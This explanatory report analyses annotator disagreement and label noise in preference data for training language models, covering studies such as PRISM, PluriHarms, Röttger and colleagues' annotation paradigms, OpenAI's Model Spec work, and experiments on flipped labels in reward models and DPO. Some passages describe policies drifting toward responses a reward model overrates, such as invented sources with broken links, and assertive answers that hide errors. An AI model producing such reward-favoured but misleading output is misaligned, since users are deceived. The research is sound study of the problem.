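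To find examples of inconsistent scoring, the team looked for PRISM annotators who had scored responses to near-identical prompts at least 15 points apart. They found 136 such pairs of scores, but many were for different responses, which may deserve different scores. Only 65 pairs had identical responses, and 44 of those also came from the same model. The team classified these 44 pairs, whose scores differed by 35 points on average.

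| Response type | Example, with one annotator's scores for the same response | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | A response that repeats the user's question: 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | Agreement that a leader of an insurrection can't be a good person: 63 and 85 | 1 |

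Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the cases show that large reversals happen but not how common they are. The four types are also interpretations. The researchers classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, but none of those on subjective or value-laden topics. They regard this pattern as evidence for their categories, but it partly follows from their method, because they had used the content to decide whether a real preference was plausible.

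Annotators can give unstable scores even when they have a preference. An annotator who has just read a cold reply may score a friendly greeting highly, then score it lower after reading a warmer one. They would still rank the three responses in the same order.

No PluriHarms annotator rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared scores for prompts with similar meanings. They found seven such pairs and judged three equivalent. On those three, an annotator's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. The researchers interpret the large gaps as constructed preferences, meaning preferences people form when asked. They doubt that inattention explains the gaps because the dataset excludes people who failed attention checks, though such checks would not catch every lapse.

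It is debatable whether the two prompts are equivalent. The first is a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and rapidly increase reactivity while ignoring alarms. The second is a request for a plan to maximise power output by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdowns. One annotator scored the first 100 and the second 0, which is hard to defend. But annotators overall also scored the first higher, with an average of 80 against 65. Many may have thought that the first described sabotage and the second a reckless way to generate more electricity.

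A pair of prompts about finding weaknesses in software gives better evidence of instability. Their average harm scores were almost equal, at 48 and 49, but 22% of annotators scored them more than 30 points apart.

For the other four pairs, one researcher decided which prompt was more harmful, and 8% of the paired scores clearly reversed that order. The team suggests that these annotators had no real attitude. In one pair, the user asks in both prompts which household objects people use to injure themselves, but says in only one that they want to avoid the risks. The researcher expected that statement to lower the harm score, but an annotator who suspects that people add such statements to get past a model's safeguards could reasonably score that prompt higher.

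### Does the measure of inconsistency capture real differences?

The most widely applicable claim in the paper uses another measure. Ghafouri and colleagues had three language models sort the PluriHarms prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each annotator and theme with at least five rated prompts, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / variance expected for the same number of prompts drawn at random from all that the annotator rated

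A ratio near 0 means that the annotator gave similar scores to all prompts on a theme, while a ratio of 1 means that those scores varied as much as scores for randomly selected prompts. The average was below 1, so annotators usually scored prompts on the same theme more alike than unrelated ones.

Annotators with ratios below the median gave harm scores 13.19 points higher, out of 100, than those above it. Across annotators, the ratio correlated with the average harm score at −0.65. The paper also reports that when five people judged each prompt, removing annotators with high ratios changed the majority label, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts.

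The ratio compares an annotator's ratings of different prompts, so it can rise because their judgement is unstable or because they distinguish carefully between prompts. For example, suppose two annotators each give 90 to half of all the prompts they see and 10 to the rest. On five prompts about privacy, the first gives 90 to all five, while the second gives 90 to the two that seek a private person's details and 10 to the three that ask how to protect one's own. The first annotator has a ratio of 0 and the second a ratio of about 1.2, even if both would give every prompt the same score again. If the ratio does measure unstable judgement, these results are important, because they mean that erratic annotators make prompts look safer than steadier ones do.

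This could also explain the link with harm scores. An annotator who treats a whole theme as dangerous gives high scores that vary little, while one who judges case by case gives some low scores and has a higher average variance. The 13-point gap may reflect a real disagreement about how strictly to judge sensitive topics. If so, removing the annotators who judge case by case would exclude their view from the data rather than reduce noise.

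The 13.19-point gap is between two halves of the annotators, so dropping the half with higher ratios would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The 18.6% is harder to interpret because it may combine two counts. According to the paper's appendix, labels changed for 17 prompts when only annotators with low ratios voted, and for 11 when only those with high ratios did. The total, 28, is 18.6% of about 150 prompts. If the published figure does combine them, removing the high-ratio annotators alone changed about 11% of labels.

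Some labels would change no matter which half of the annotators the researchers removed, because when annotators are closely divided on a prompt, a vote of five can go either way. In the simulation, they compared each half with the full group but not with a random half, so the share of changes due to inconsistency is unknown. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering annotators by these measures would improve a reward model. Showing PluriHarms annotators the same prompts again after a delay would test their consistency more directly.

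## Should disagreement be removed as noise or kept as evidence of value conflict?

Developers whose annotators disagree can correct labels, take a vote, rewrite the instructions or keep every answer. The right choice depends on what the labels are for. A label that records whether a response breaks a rule can be wrong even when most annotators chose it, while one that records an annotator's opinion is wrong only if it misreports that opinion. Many datasets come without a stated purpose for their labels, so researchers disagree about what a disputed label means.

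### Three views of a disputed label

Some developers collect labels to put a specification into practice, and on this view a label that departs from the specification is an error. For example, social media companies need moderation models that apply a written content policy, so an annotator who finds the policy too strict still has to follow it. Developers of language models increasingly have such documents too. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company's models should behave, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a shared framework for training and evaluation. The best argument for this view is accountability, because the public can read a written rule, object to it and check whether a model follows it, which they can't do with the average opinion of a few dozen contractors.

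Other researchers think that disagreement about harm or fairness is information, and that deleting it imposes the majority's values on everyone else. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued for this in 2015 under the name "crowd truth", which replaces a single correct label with the spread of people's answers. In 2022, Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed "jury learning", which predicts how a group of annotators with chosen demographic traits would judge a text. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues made a similar case for language models in a 2024 paper on "pluralistic alignment".

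For example, suppose 18% of people hold a minority view on every item in a dataset. If one randomly chosen annotator labels each item, about 18% of the labels will reflect that view. If five annotators vote on each item, the minority view will win on only about 4% of items, and on even fewer with more voters.

Ghafouri and colleagues object that both sides assume the answers express preferences, when some, such as one annotator's wildly varying scores for the same greeting, do not. But they think it can be reasonable to train on some unstable answers. For example, an annotator who chooses response A over B 75% of the time has a weak preference for A.

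Ghafouri and colleagues argue that different problems need different remedies, so a better statistical model, such as one with a separate error rate for each annotator, would not be enough. Developers can discard answers that don't reflect a preference, but if annotators understood the question in different ways, developers need to reword it.

### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) name the two purposes a label can have. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply one belief set out in the guidelines, while in descriptive annotation they give their own opinions. Röttger and colleagues consider neither better in general, but they warn that a dataset whose creators never chose between them captures neither a range of beliefs nor one consistent belief.

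The meaning of an agreement rate depends on whether disagreement is treated as noise or as evidence of value conflict. Suppose a user who has just been burgled asks how thieves open a common type of door lock, and a model names the tool and outlines the method. Of 100 annotators, 82 call the response safe and 18 call it unsafe. Two annotators picked at random agree 70% of the time.

If the task was prescriptive, the annotators were applying a safety policy. Suppose the policy forbids any steps that a reader could follow to open a lock without its key, whatever the user's reason for asking. If the outline is complete enough to follow, the 82 are wrong, perhaps because they felt sorry for the user, and a majority vote would make their mistake the official label. If the outline is too vague to follow, the 18 are wrong. The policy may also fail to define how much detail counts as a step, in which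 case nobody has misapplied it and the policy needs rewriting. In each case, 70% agreement is a fault whose cause the developers should find.

If the task was descriptive, the annotators answered a question such as "Do you personally think this response is harmful?", and the 82 to 18 split is itself the result. Some of the 18 may have misread the response, but the others may give more weight to potential burglary victims than to this user's curiosity. Röttger and colleagues point out that agreement can't measure the quality of descriptive data and at best shows how subjective the task is.

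Röttger and colleagues also tested how much the instructions matter. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The last two columns of the table are estimates from the published agreement rates and kappas.

| Question and instructions | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Labels that were "hateful" | If one annotator flagged a post, chance that another did |
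|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 | About 20% | About 36% |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 | About 20% | About 32% |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 | About 17% | About 82% |

Detailed guidelines cut the share of disagreeing pairs from 26% to 6%. Annotators who had them flagged nearly as many posts as the others, so they didn't reach agreement by calling almost everything harmless. The short definition made no difference, and annotators who received it disagreed about mostly the same posts as those who gave personal opinions. A developer who supplies a one-sentence definition of harm may therefore believe that annotators are applying a rule when they are mostly giving their own views.

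This also limits where the specification argument applies. Anthropic's early annotators, for example, decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Their labels can contain slips, but their sincere answers can't be treated as departures from a rule, because no written rule defined those terms.

High agreement doesn't show that a rule is good. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes how researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles sorted television programmes by violence. The team focused on getting its annotators to agree, and *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime series full of fights. The annotators applied the definitions consistently, but few viewers would recognise the result as a measure of violence.

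Kraus and Kroll recommend sorting tasks by how subjective they are. Disagreement about how often a name appears in a document is noise because there is one right count, while disagreement about whether a remark is sexist is information because annotators have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. In the hate speech experiment, however, annotators disagreed widely or very little about the same posts, depending on the instructions. Developers therefore can't rely only on a task's subject to decide how to treat disagreement. They also have to decide whether they want to apply a policy or learn what people think.

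### If the model can act only one way

The most common objection to keeping disagreement is practical. When the burglary victim asks about the lock, the model has to either explain the method or decline, and a record of 82 opinions against 18 doesn't determine which it should do.

Developers can choose a behaviour and still keep a record of who objected to it. They also may not need the same behaviour everywhere. OpenAI's specification separates fixed rules from defaults that users or developers can override, and OpenAI acknowledges that the defaults will not work for everyone. For example, a company that trains locksmiths might want a fuller answer about picking locks than a general chatbot gives.

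The objection is stronger for severe harms, where a developer can't let each user choose the rule. People also seem to disagree less about such harms. Röttger and colleagues cite an eight-country study in which views on sexually explicit language varied widely, but people in every country rated support for mass murder or human trafficking as very harmful.

Forced choices can also make people look more divided than they are. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants which of three responses to each prompt were acceptable, letting them accept any number. Three participants judged each of the 107 prompts, which covered subjects such as religion, language and work. In 70% of cases, a participant judging a prompt accepted more than one response. Two people who accept both A and B may still choose differently when an interface makes them pick one, and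 the dataset then records a disagreement.

Chua and colleagues put more emphasis on their finding that, on 79% of prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more of the three participants. Keeping a single winner on those prompts would discard an answer with majority support. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because participants accepted 65% of all responses, and random acceptance at that rate would produce the same result on about 80% of prompts.

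To rule out indiscriminate acceptance, Chua and colleagues checked whether participants who accepted more responses tended to accept less popular ones. They found no such link, but random acceptance would produce none either, because the number of responses one person accepts would be unrelated to what the others accept. The participants' written reasons are more persuasive. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three accepted some pragmatic advice. Two also accepted a response that weighed moral principle against career obligations, because they found its options realistic.

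The study also reports that picking one winner per prompt made response A look dominant, with 57 wins to 36 for B and 14 for C. But 41% of prompts had no outright winner, and B received slightly more acceptances than A overall. If the researchers' software gave ties to the response listed first, that could explain much of A's lead.

Even so, asking people which responses they would accept lets developers look for the one that the fewest people reject, which they can't identify from a forced choice. For the lock question, that might be advice on which locks resist the method, without an explanation of how the method works.

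### Whose majority counts?

The majority label can be wrong, and the majority view among annotators may not be the majority view in any other group. On the DICES conversations, experts in safety guidelines rejected the annotators' majority label about a third of the time. A developer applying a policy can easily answer this objection to majority voting, because the policy determines the correct label and the vote is only a rough estimate of it.

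The objection is harder to answer for opinion data, because annotators are whoever a contractor could hire rather than the people a model will affect. Even an accurate record of their disagreements may leave out the views that matter most. Some researchers therefore recruit annotators who have a specific perspective. Röttger and colleagues mention a harassment dataset labelled by the women journalists who were harassed, and another project that recruited feminist activists alongside crowdworkers.

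Another difficulty is the number of annotators needed. Three labels per item can reveal a disagreement but not how the public divides over it. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative spread of beliefs about one item takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators. One toxicity study recruited 641 people but had them label only 15 examples. Methods such as jury learning need fewer labels from each person because they combine information across groups of similar annotators, but they assume that people in a group judge alike.

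Annotators in the minority can be wrong, as can whole groups. Röttger and colleagues cite evidence that non-Black annotators are more likely than Black annotators to rate African American English as toxic. If an annotator misunderstands a phrase in a dialect they don't speak, the label is a systematic error, even if it is sincere, stable and shared by many others. A difference between groups is therefore a reason to investigate the labels before deciding whether to keep them.

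### Does keeping disagreement excuse careless work?

A team with sloppy instructions and inattentive annotators could describe the resulting disagreement as a diversity of perspectives. Kraus and Kroll take this risk seriously and reject the idea of keeping every answer to a subjective question, because annotators make mistakes even on subjective tasks. They advise teams to train annotators with practice items, keep sessions short and run a small pilot first. The team then reads the disputed items from the pilot and asks whether each dispute comes from a mistake, an ambiguous instruction or a personal judgement that no clarification would remove.

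Kraus and Kroll's own case study shows how hard this is to do. They work at Cisco and were choosing between two classifiers meant to stop a workplace chatbot from receiving controversial questions. On 7,795 test questions, one classifier flagged 87 and the other 1,052. They recruited people who resembled the chatbot's users, and 80 of them rated 50 questions that only the stricter classifier had flagged. Each question received about 16 ratings of "yes", "maybe" or "no" on whether it called for a subjective or value-based response.

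Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.21, but the average rating for most questions was on the "yes" side. Kraus and Kroll therefore recommended the stricter classifier as the better match for users' preferences.

The study's design makes this result less decisive. Participants rated whether a question involved values, not whether they wanted the chatbot to refuse it, and someone may well want an answer to a value-laden question. Averaging the ratings also hid the disagreement that the study set out to use, since a question that everyone rated "maybe" gets the same average as one that split people evenly between "yes" and "no". An attention check removed six people, but no participant rated a question twice, so the low alpha could reflect differences between people, individuals' unstable opinions, or both.

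### Who writes the rule?

Detailed guidelines can bring annotators close to full agreement, but someone has to decide what the guidelines require. A policy on lock-picking settles the dispute between the 82 and the 18 before any annotator sees the response. Critics of prescriptive annotation therefore object that it moves the value conflict to the policy writers but does not resolve it.

Röttger and colleagues accept that choosing one belief risks disregarding the others, especially if marginalised people have no part in the process. They reply that a written rule at least makes the choice visible, so people can challenge it. Visibility helps only if objections can change the rule. OpenAI has tested one way of collecting objections.

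In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four responses per prompt for 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might differ. GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, which the participants didn't read. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time on average. They disagreed with it mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

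The 80% measures participants' agreement with GPT-5 Thinking's interpretation of the Model Spec. OpenAI calls the Model Spec "inherently underspecified" and cites a sentence telling the model to fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, which could justify several different rankings. GPT-5 Thinking had also learned from data on human preferences, so it may have matched the participants for reasons unrelated to the Model Spec. Having it rank the responses without the Model Spec would show how much of the agreement the document accounts for.

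An average can also hide a lot of individual disagreement. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), the same participants also rated and wrote criteria for a good response to each prompt. In a follow-up with 982 people, scores based on these criteria predicted an individual's choice between two responses a little over 60% of the time, but matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. OpenAI's 80% would mean much broader support for the Model Spec if it measured matches with individuals rather than with a combined ranking.

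*CoVal* also shows how easily a summary can lose a conflict. On a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include relevant Islamic context. The full dataset keeps both, but a condensed version, limited to at most four compatible criteria per prompt, omits both. The condensed version matched the crowd's combined ranking about as well as the full one did (76% against 75%). But that test can't show what a minority lost, because the combined ranking favours the dominant view. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the condensed criteria often reflect dominant perspectives, and that any single score for a divided crowd is a compromise.

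OpenAI adopted some of the changes that participants' answers suggested, deferred others, and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. Its staff also considered risks that people judging one prompt at a time would not see, such as large-scale political manipulation. That is a reasonable way to write a policy, but the company still made the final decision. It didn't ask participants whether the changes reflected their views. It also focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research.

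It is also unclear how consistently people could apply such a broad document. The hate speech guidelines covered a single yes-or-no question, while *SpecEval* (2025) describes OpenAI's specification as ranging from explicit safety constraints, such as avoiding extremist content, to subjective traits such as empathy and "rational optimism". The 94% agreement on hate speech therefore gives little reason to expect similar agreement on whether a response is rationally optimistic.

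### Choosing between correction, rewriting, a policy decision and preservation

Developers can combine the strengths of the three views by testing disputed items in stages. Before collecting labels, they should decide whether annotators should apply a policy or give an opinion. If there is a policy, annotators should also record which rule they relied on. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually don't, so their labels can't be traced to specific rules. With that record, a developer can tell whether two annotators read the same rule differently or relied on different rules.

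The next step is to show a sample of disputed items to the same annotators again after a delay. The recheck should include annotators on both sides of each dispute, because rechecking only the minority would remove mistakes from one side and make the majority look larger than it is. Annotators who give the same answer both times can then explain their reasoning to each other. They should give their final labels privately, since people in a discussion sometimes go along with others without changing their minds.

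If the discussion shows that people understood the instructions differently, the developer rewrites the instructions and has new annotators label the items. A rise in agreement would show that the new wording is clearer. But if the developer can make a rule clearer only by siding with one group's values, the change is a policy decision, and the person responsible for the policy should make it openly instead of leaving it to whoever edits the guidelines.

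| Finding | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| An annotator reverses their answer when they see the item again | A slip, a close call or no settled preference | Correct identifiable slips; record close calls as ties; discard or give less weight to the rest |
| An annotator changes their answer after learning of a fact they had missed | A mistake | Correct the label |
| Annotators interpret a term differently or rely on different rules | Unclear instructions | Rewrite the instructions and collect new labels |
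| Annotators understand the rule, but any clearer version would favour one side's values | A value conflict that the policy has not settled | Make a policy decision and publish the reason |
| Groups differ consistently because one lacks relevant knowledge, such as of a dialect | Systematic error | Correct the labels with help from people who have that knowledge |
| Answers stay the same after a delay and a discussion, whether or not they follow group lines | A contested item | Preserve the spread of answers, and decide the model's behaviour separately |

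Suppose the developers in the lock example wanted opinions and put all 100 annotators through these checks. When they see the response again, six of the 82 who called it safe and four of the 18 who called it unsafe reverse their answers, and the developers set those ten aside. In the discussion, five of the remaining 14 objectors learn that the outline omits a step they thought it contained and change their labels to safe. The other nine understood the response and still think a chatbot shouldn't describe the method to strangers. The minority has shrunk from 18% of the original labels to 10% of the remaining 90, and the developers should keep those nine labels in the dataset even if they decide that the model will answer the question.

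## What does label noise do to a reward model and to the model trained on it?

Random errors in the labels shrink the differences between a reward model's scores, but with enough data the model can still rank responses correctly. Systematic errors change the ranking, and more data reinforces the mistake. Both kinds of error can harm the policy, because training pushes it towards whatever scores highest, including responses that the reward model overrates.

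### How random flips shrink the scores

Suppose a share P of annotators would choose response A over response B if nobody slipped, and a random mistake reverses each choice with probability ε. The dataset then names A as the winner with probability

P(1 − ε) + (1 − P)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)P

If ε is below one half, this probability is above 0.5 whenever P is. The response that most people prefer still wins most of its comparisons, so the ranking survives. But every probability moves towards 0.5, and none can exceed 1 − ε, however much better A is. In the Bradley–Terry model, a probability of 1 − ε corresponds to a score gap of

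ln((1 − ε)/ε)

which is the largest gap that the labels on a single pair can support. The table shows the effect at 16.4% and 24.5% flips, the rates implied by InstructGPT's and Anthropic's agreement figures if every disagreement was an independent mistake.

| True score gap | Gap in the labels at 16.4% flips | Gap in the labels at 24.5% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.82 |
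| 4 | 1.54 | 1.08 |
| Unlimited | 1.63 | 1.13 |

The score gap is limited because the loss gives a larger gradient to labels that contradict the reward model's scores. When the model scores A 1.63 points above B, a label favouring B narrows the gap 5.1 times as strongly as a label favouring A widens it. If 16.4% of labels are flipped, a pair with an obvious winner has 5.1 correct labels for every wrong one, so the two effects balance and training stops widening the gap.

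Flipped labels shrink large score gaps more than small ones, so no single set of scores fits the labels exactly. Suppose A is 2 points better than B, and B is 2 points better than C. If 16.4% of labels are flipped, they imply a gap of 1.13 for each of those pairs, which adds up to 2.26, but a gap of only 1.54 between A and C. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting scores put A about 1.85 points above C. Scores can therefore end up further apart than the limit for a single pair.

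The Bradley–Terry model has no term for labelling mistakes, so it can't distinguish a close call from a clear preference that annotators often mislabelled. If 70% of the labels favour A, the formula gives a reward gap of 0.85 between A and B. That is correct if 30% of annotators really preferred B. If 16.4% of the labels were flipped by mistake, about 80% of annotators preferred A and the gap should be 1.37, and if 30% were flipped, all of them preferred A.

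### How much more data flips require

Random flips cancel out over many labels, but they increase the number of labels needed to detect a weak preference. Suppose 55% of annotators would choose A. If 16.4% of labels are randomly flipped, A wins 53.4% of the recorded choices. For a 95% chance that most labels favour A, developers would need about 270 labels with no flips, 600 with 16.4% flipped, or 1,040 with 24.5% flipped.

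Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so for weak preferences the data requirement grows as

1/(1 − 2ε)²

If a fraction ε of labels are flipped, a team needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as it would with perfect labels. This multiple is 2.2 at a 16.4% flip rate and 3.8 at 24.5%. If all disagreements are independent mistakes, (1 − 2ε)² equals 2a − 1, where a is the rate at which two annotators agree. On a balanced two-way choice, 2a − 1 is the chance-corrected agreement, or kappa, so a team with a kappa of 0.45 needs 1/0.45, or 2.2, times as much data.

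The number of noisy comparisons needed to match one clean comparison rises steeply as the flip rate approaches 50%. By this formula, 100,000 comparisons are equivalent to 36,000 clean ones when 20% of labels are flipped, 16,000 at 30%, 4,000 at 40% and 1,000 at 45%.

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) derives a similar result for DPO and related methods. It assumes that a language model's internal representations of the prompts form two clusters with opposite correct answers. When the clusters are loose or close together, the data needed to keep errors low grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), ignoring logarithmic factors, where γ measures how tightly packed each cluster is. The proof covers short training runs, not training until the model fits its data almost perfectly.

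Im and Li then trained Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model, on statements that express particular attitudes, and reversed up to half of the labels. Accuracy stayed high with more reversed labels for willingness to make "acausal trades" (deals between parties that cannot communicate) than for a desire to remove safety precautions. The model's representations of the two sides were much further apart for the first topic. A smaller Llama model separated the two sides less clearly on both topics and lost accuracy with fewer reversed labels, so tolerance for reversed labels depends on the model as well as the dataset. These tests measured how often the model favoured the right answer, not the quality of what it wrote.

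### Errors that more data does not remove

Anthropic's annotators often preferred responses with broken web links, probably because they didn't open the links. A reward model trained on such choices can learn to score an invented source above an honest statement that the language model has no source.

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 pairs, and in 200 of them the worse response includes an impressive but broken link. On those pairs, 80% of annotators choose the response with the link. Annotators make no other mistakes, so 16% of all labels are wrong. In a second dataset, 16% of labels are also wrong, but the errors are spread at random across all pairs. The table shows how many pairs in each dataset would have the wrong majority label, on average.

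| Labels per pair | Random errors | Broken links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 160 |
| 5 | 32 | 188 |
| 25 | 0 | 200 |

Voting removes the random errors but makes the systematic ones almost completely consistent. Collecting new pairs doesn't correct the systematic errors either, because annotators favour responses with links in those pairs too.

Testing the reward model on more labels from the same annotators would not reveal the problem. In the first dataset, a reward model that had learned to favour the links would match 96% of individual labels, while one that always scored the better response higher would match only 84%.

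Tom Hosking and colleagues measured one such bias in 2023. They had language models write responses of varying assertiveness and found that annotators were less likely to notice factual errors in the more assertive ones. They also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive.

Length can be just as misleading. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which, judging by its name, prefers longer answers. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, it picked the correct one 50% of the time in mathematics but 31% of the time in programming. A reward model that learned from annotators to favour length would therefore do worse than chance on those programming questions.

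### Reward models trained on flipped labels

Several teams have deliberately flipped labels to see how much label noise a reward model can tolerate. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, did this with four public datasets: HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpful and harmless data), UltraFeedback (responses and rankings from language models), LMSYS (votes by users of a chatbot comparison site) and PKU-SafeRLHF. They report that accuracy changed little until they flipped 30% to 40% of the labels. The table shows how much of its best accuracy each reward model kept with 30% of labels flipped, with one column for each base language model.

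| Dataset | Opt-350m | TinyLlama-1B | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |

These percentages understate the loss, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If a reward model was 70% accurate at its best, keeping 90% of that accuracy would leave it at 63% and remove about a third of its advantage over guessing. Keeping 78.9% would leave it at 55% and remove about three quarters of that advantage. "Little changed" therefore fairly describes some of these results, but not those of Llama2-7B on Anthropic's data. The chat version of the same model may have done better on that dataset because Meta had already used part of it to train the model.

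Flipping labels also reduced accuracy on Anthropic's data more than the formula for effective dataset size predicts. Under that formula, a dataset with 30% of its labels flipped should be worth about as much as a clean dataset 16% of its size. Shen and colleagues found that 10% to 25% of Anthropic's data, depending on the model, was enough to reach 95% of full accuracy. With 30% of labels flipped, however, all four models fell short of 95%. The formula is only a rough guide here, but the models may have memorised some of the flipped labels, which a smaller clean dataset would not have contained.

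As more labels were flipped, the reward models became less confident, even where their accuracy held up. Their predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5, as expected if no pair's recorded probability can exceed 1 − ε. This happened fastest on Anthropic's data and LMSYS. Shen and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's labels may already have been noisier. If 24.5% of labels are already wrong at random, flipping a random 30% of all labels raises the share of wrong labels to only about 40%, because some flips correct existing errors.

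On UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels also brought the predicted probabilities closer to the actual success rates, reducing the average discrepancy from 0.183 to 0.086. This was not a real improvement, because even a useless reward model that gave every response a 50% chance of winning would have no discrepancy.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a related test in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, replacing some of the ratings in HelpSteer2 with random ones. HelpSteer2's annotators rate on a seven-point scale how much better one response is than the other. Random ratings favour the right response about as often as the wrong one, so replacing half of the ratings weakens the signal about as much as reversing a quarter of them.

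| Ratings replaced at random | Accuracy on RewardBench, a test for reward models | Safety questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 89.7% | 80.4% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 88.5% | 72.2% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 87.8% | 61.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 74.3% | 72.4% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 48.0% | 66.8% |

Accuracy on safety questions barely fell until more than half of the ratings were random. The erratic results for reasoning suggest that chance differences between training runs can be large, so the 4-point overall drop with 25% of ratings random may not be reliable. On a second benchmark, accuracy at that noise level was the same as with the original ratings.

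The team also tested what it calls "systematic shift noise", moving ratings one step up or down the scale. Even when every rating was moved, RewardBench accuracy was 84.6%. But the team chose the direction at random, so the shifts tended to cancel out, and a single step can't reverse a preference. The result shows that small random errors in preference strength do little harm, but not that a reward model can withstand a bias towards length or broken links.

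### Policies trained on flipped labels

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) measures how label noise affects a policy. The researchers used a large reward model to label which response in each pair was better, and treated those labels as correct. They reversed a chosen share of the labels and trained a smaller language model on the resulting data with DPO. They then used the large reward model to measure how often the trained model's responses beat those it had written before DPO. The experiment covered summaries of Reddit posts and replies to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data.

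Another 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when fewer than 30% of labels were flipped, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when more than 40% were. The formula relating label noise to the dataset's value helps explain this pattern. Going from 20% to 30% flips reduces that value by a little over half, while going from 40% to 50% reduces it to zero. At 45% flips, the trained model still won more than half of its comparisons. At 50%, when the labels were random, it won fewer than half, so training had made it worse.

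Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between purely random flips and two kinds of noise that mostly affect close pairs. None of the three consistently favours a feature such as length, so the experiment provides little evidence about systematic error.

They estimate that 20% to 40% of the preferences used to train language models are noisy, but this treats every disagreement as an error. For instance, they count as noise the 35% to 37% of annotators' choices that Meta's reward models failed to predict, although in some of those cases the reward model was wrong, not the annotator. If the true flip rate is nearer 16%, their results suggest that small changes in it would have modest effects on the policy.

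Pan and colleagues tested reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. After flipping labels in a safety dataset, they trained one reward model in the ordinary way and another with a method that filters out suspicious labels. Filtering reduced the reward model's mean squared error by 36%, but the resulting policies were only slightly safer. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, the safety score rose from 72.7% to 74.5% on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and from 21.7% to 26.8% on FFT, another safety test. The comparison doesn't include a policy trained on the original labels, so we can't tell how much the flips reduced safety.

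### Why accuracy and policy quality can diverge

A reward model's accuracy depends only on which of two responses it scores higher, but the size of the gap also affects the policy trained on it. In theory, training multiplies the odds that the policy writes A rather than B by e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. Suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often, and β is 0.5, the value Gao and colleagues used. If A scores 2 points higher, the policy should write B instead of A about 2% of the time. If flipping 16.4% of the labels shrinks the gap to 1.13, it should write B about 9% of the time, although the reward model's accuracy on that pair hasn't changed.

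Developers can partly make up for this by weakening the penalty, but that also lets the policy move further towards responses that the reward model overrates.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how badly a reward model gets a pair wrong. Afsharrad and colleagues found that a standard Bradley–Terry reward model misranked 433 RewardBench pairs, by an average of 3.8 points and by as much as 20. A model trained on the strength of annotators' preferences misranked 282 pairs, by an average of 0.5 points. Part of the difference in average error may arise because the two models' scores are on different scales. Still, one response that a reward model overrates by 20 points can influence a policy far more than many pairs misranked by a small margin.

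Frick and colleagues tested whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the model trained with it. They used nine reward models to rank responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then trained a separate copy of Llama on each set of rankings with DPO. Users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the nine trained copies and three unmodified Llama models.

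Accuracy on human preference labels was the best single predictor of how the trained models ranked. The team reports a correlation of 0.77 between its evaluations and the final results. Scores on RewardBench, which developers often use to choose a reward model, correlated negatively with those results. How well a reward model ranked 20 existing chatbots overall was almost unrelated to the quality of the policy trained with it.

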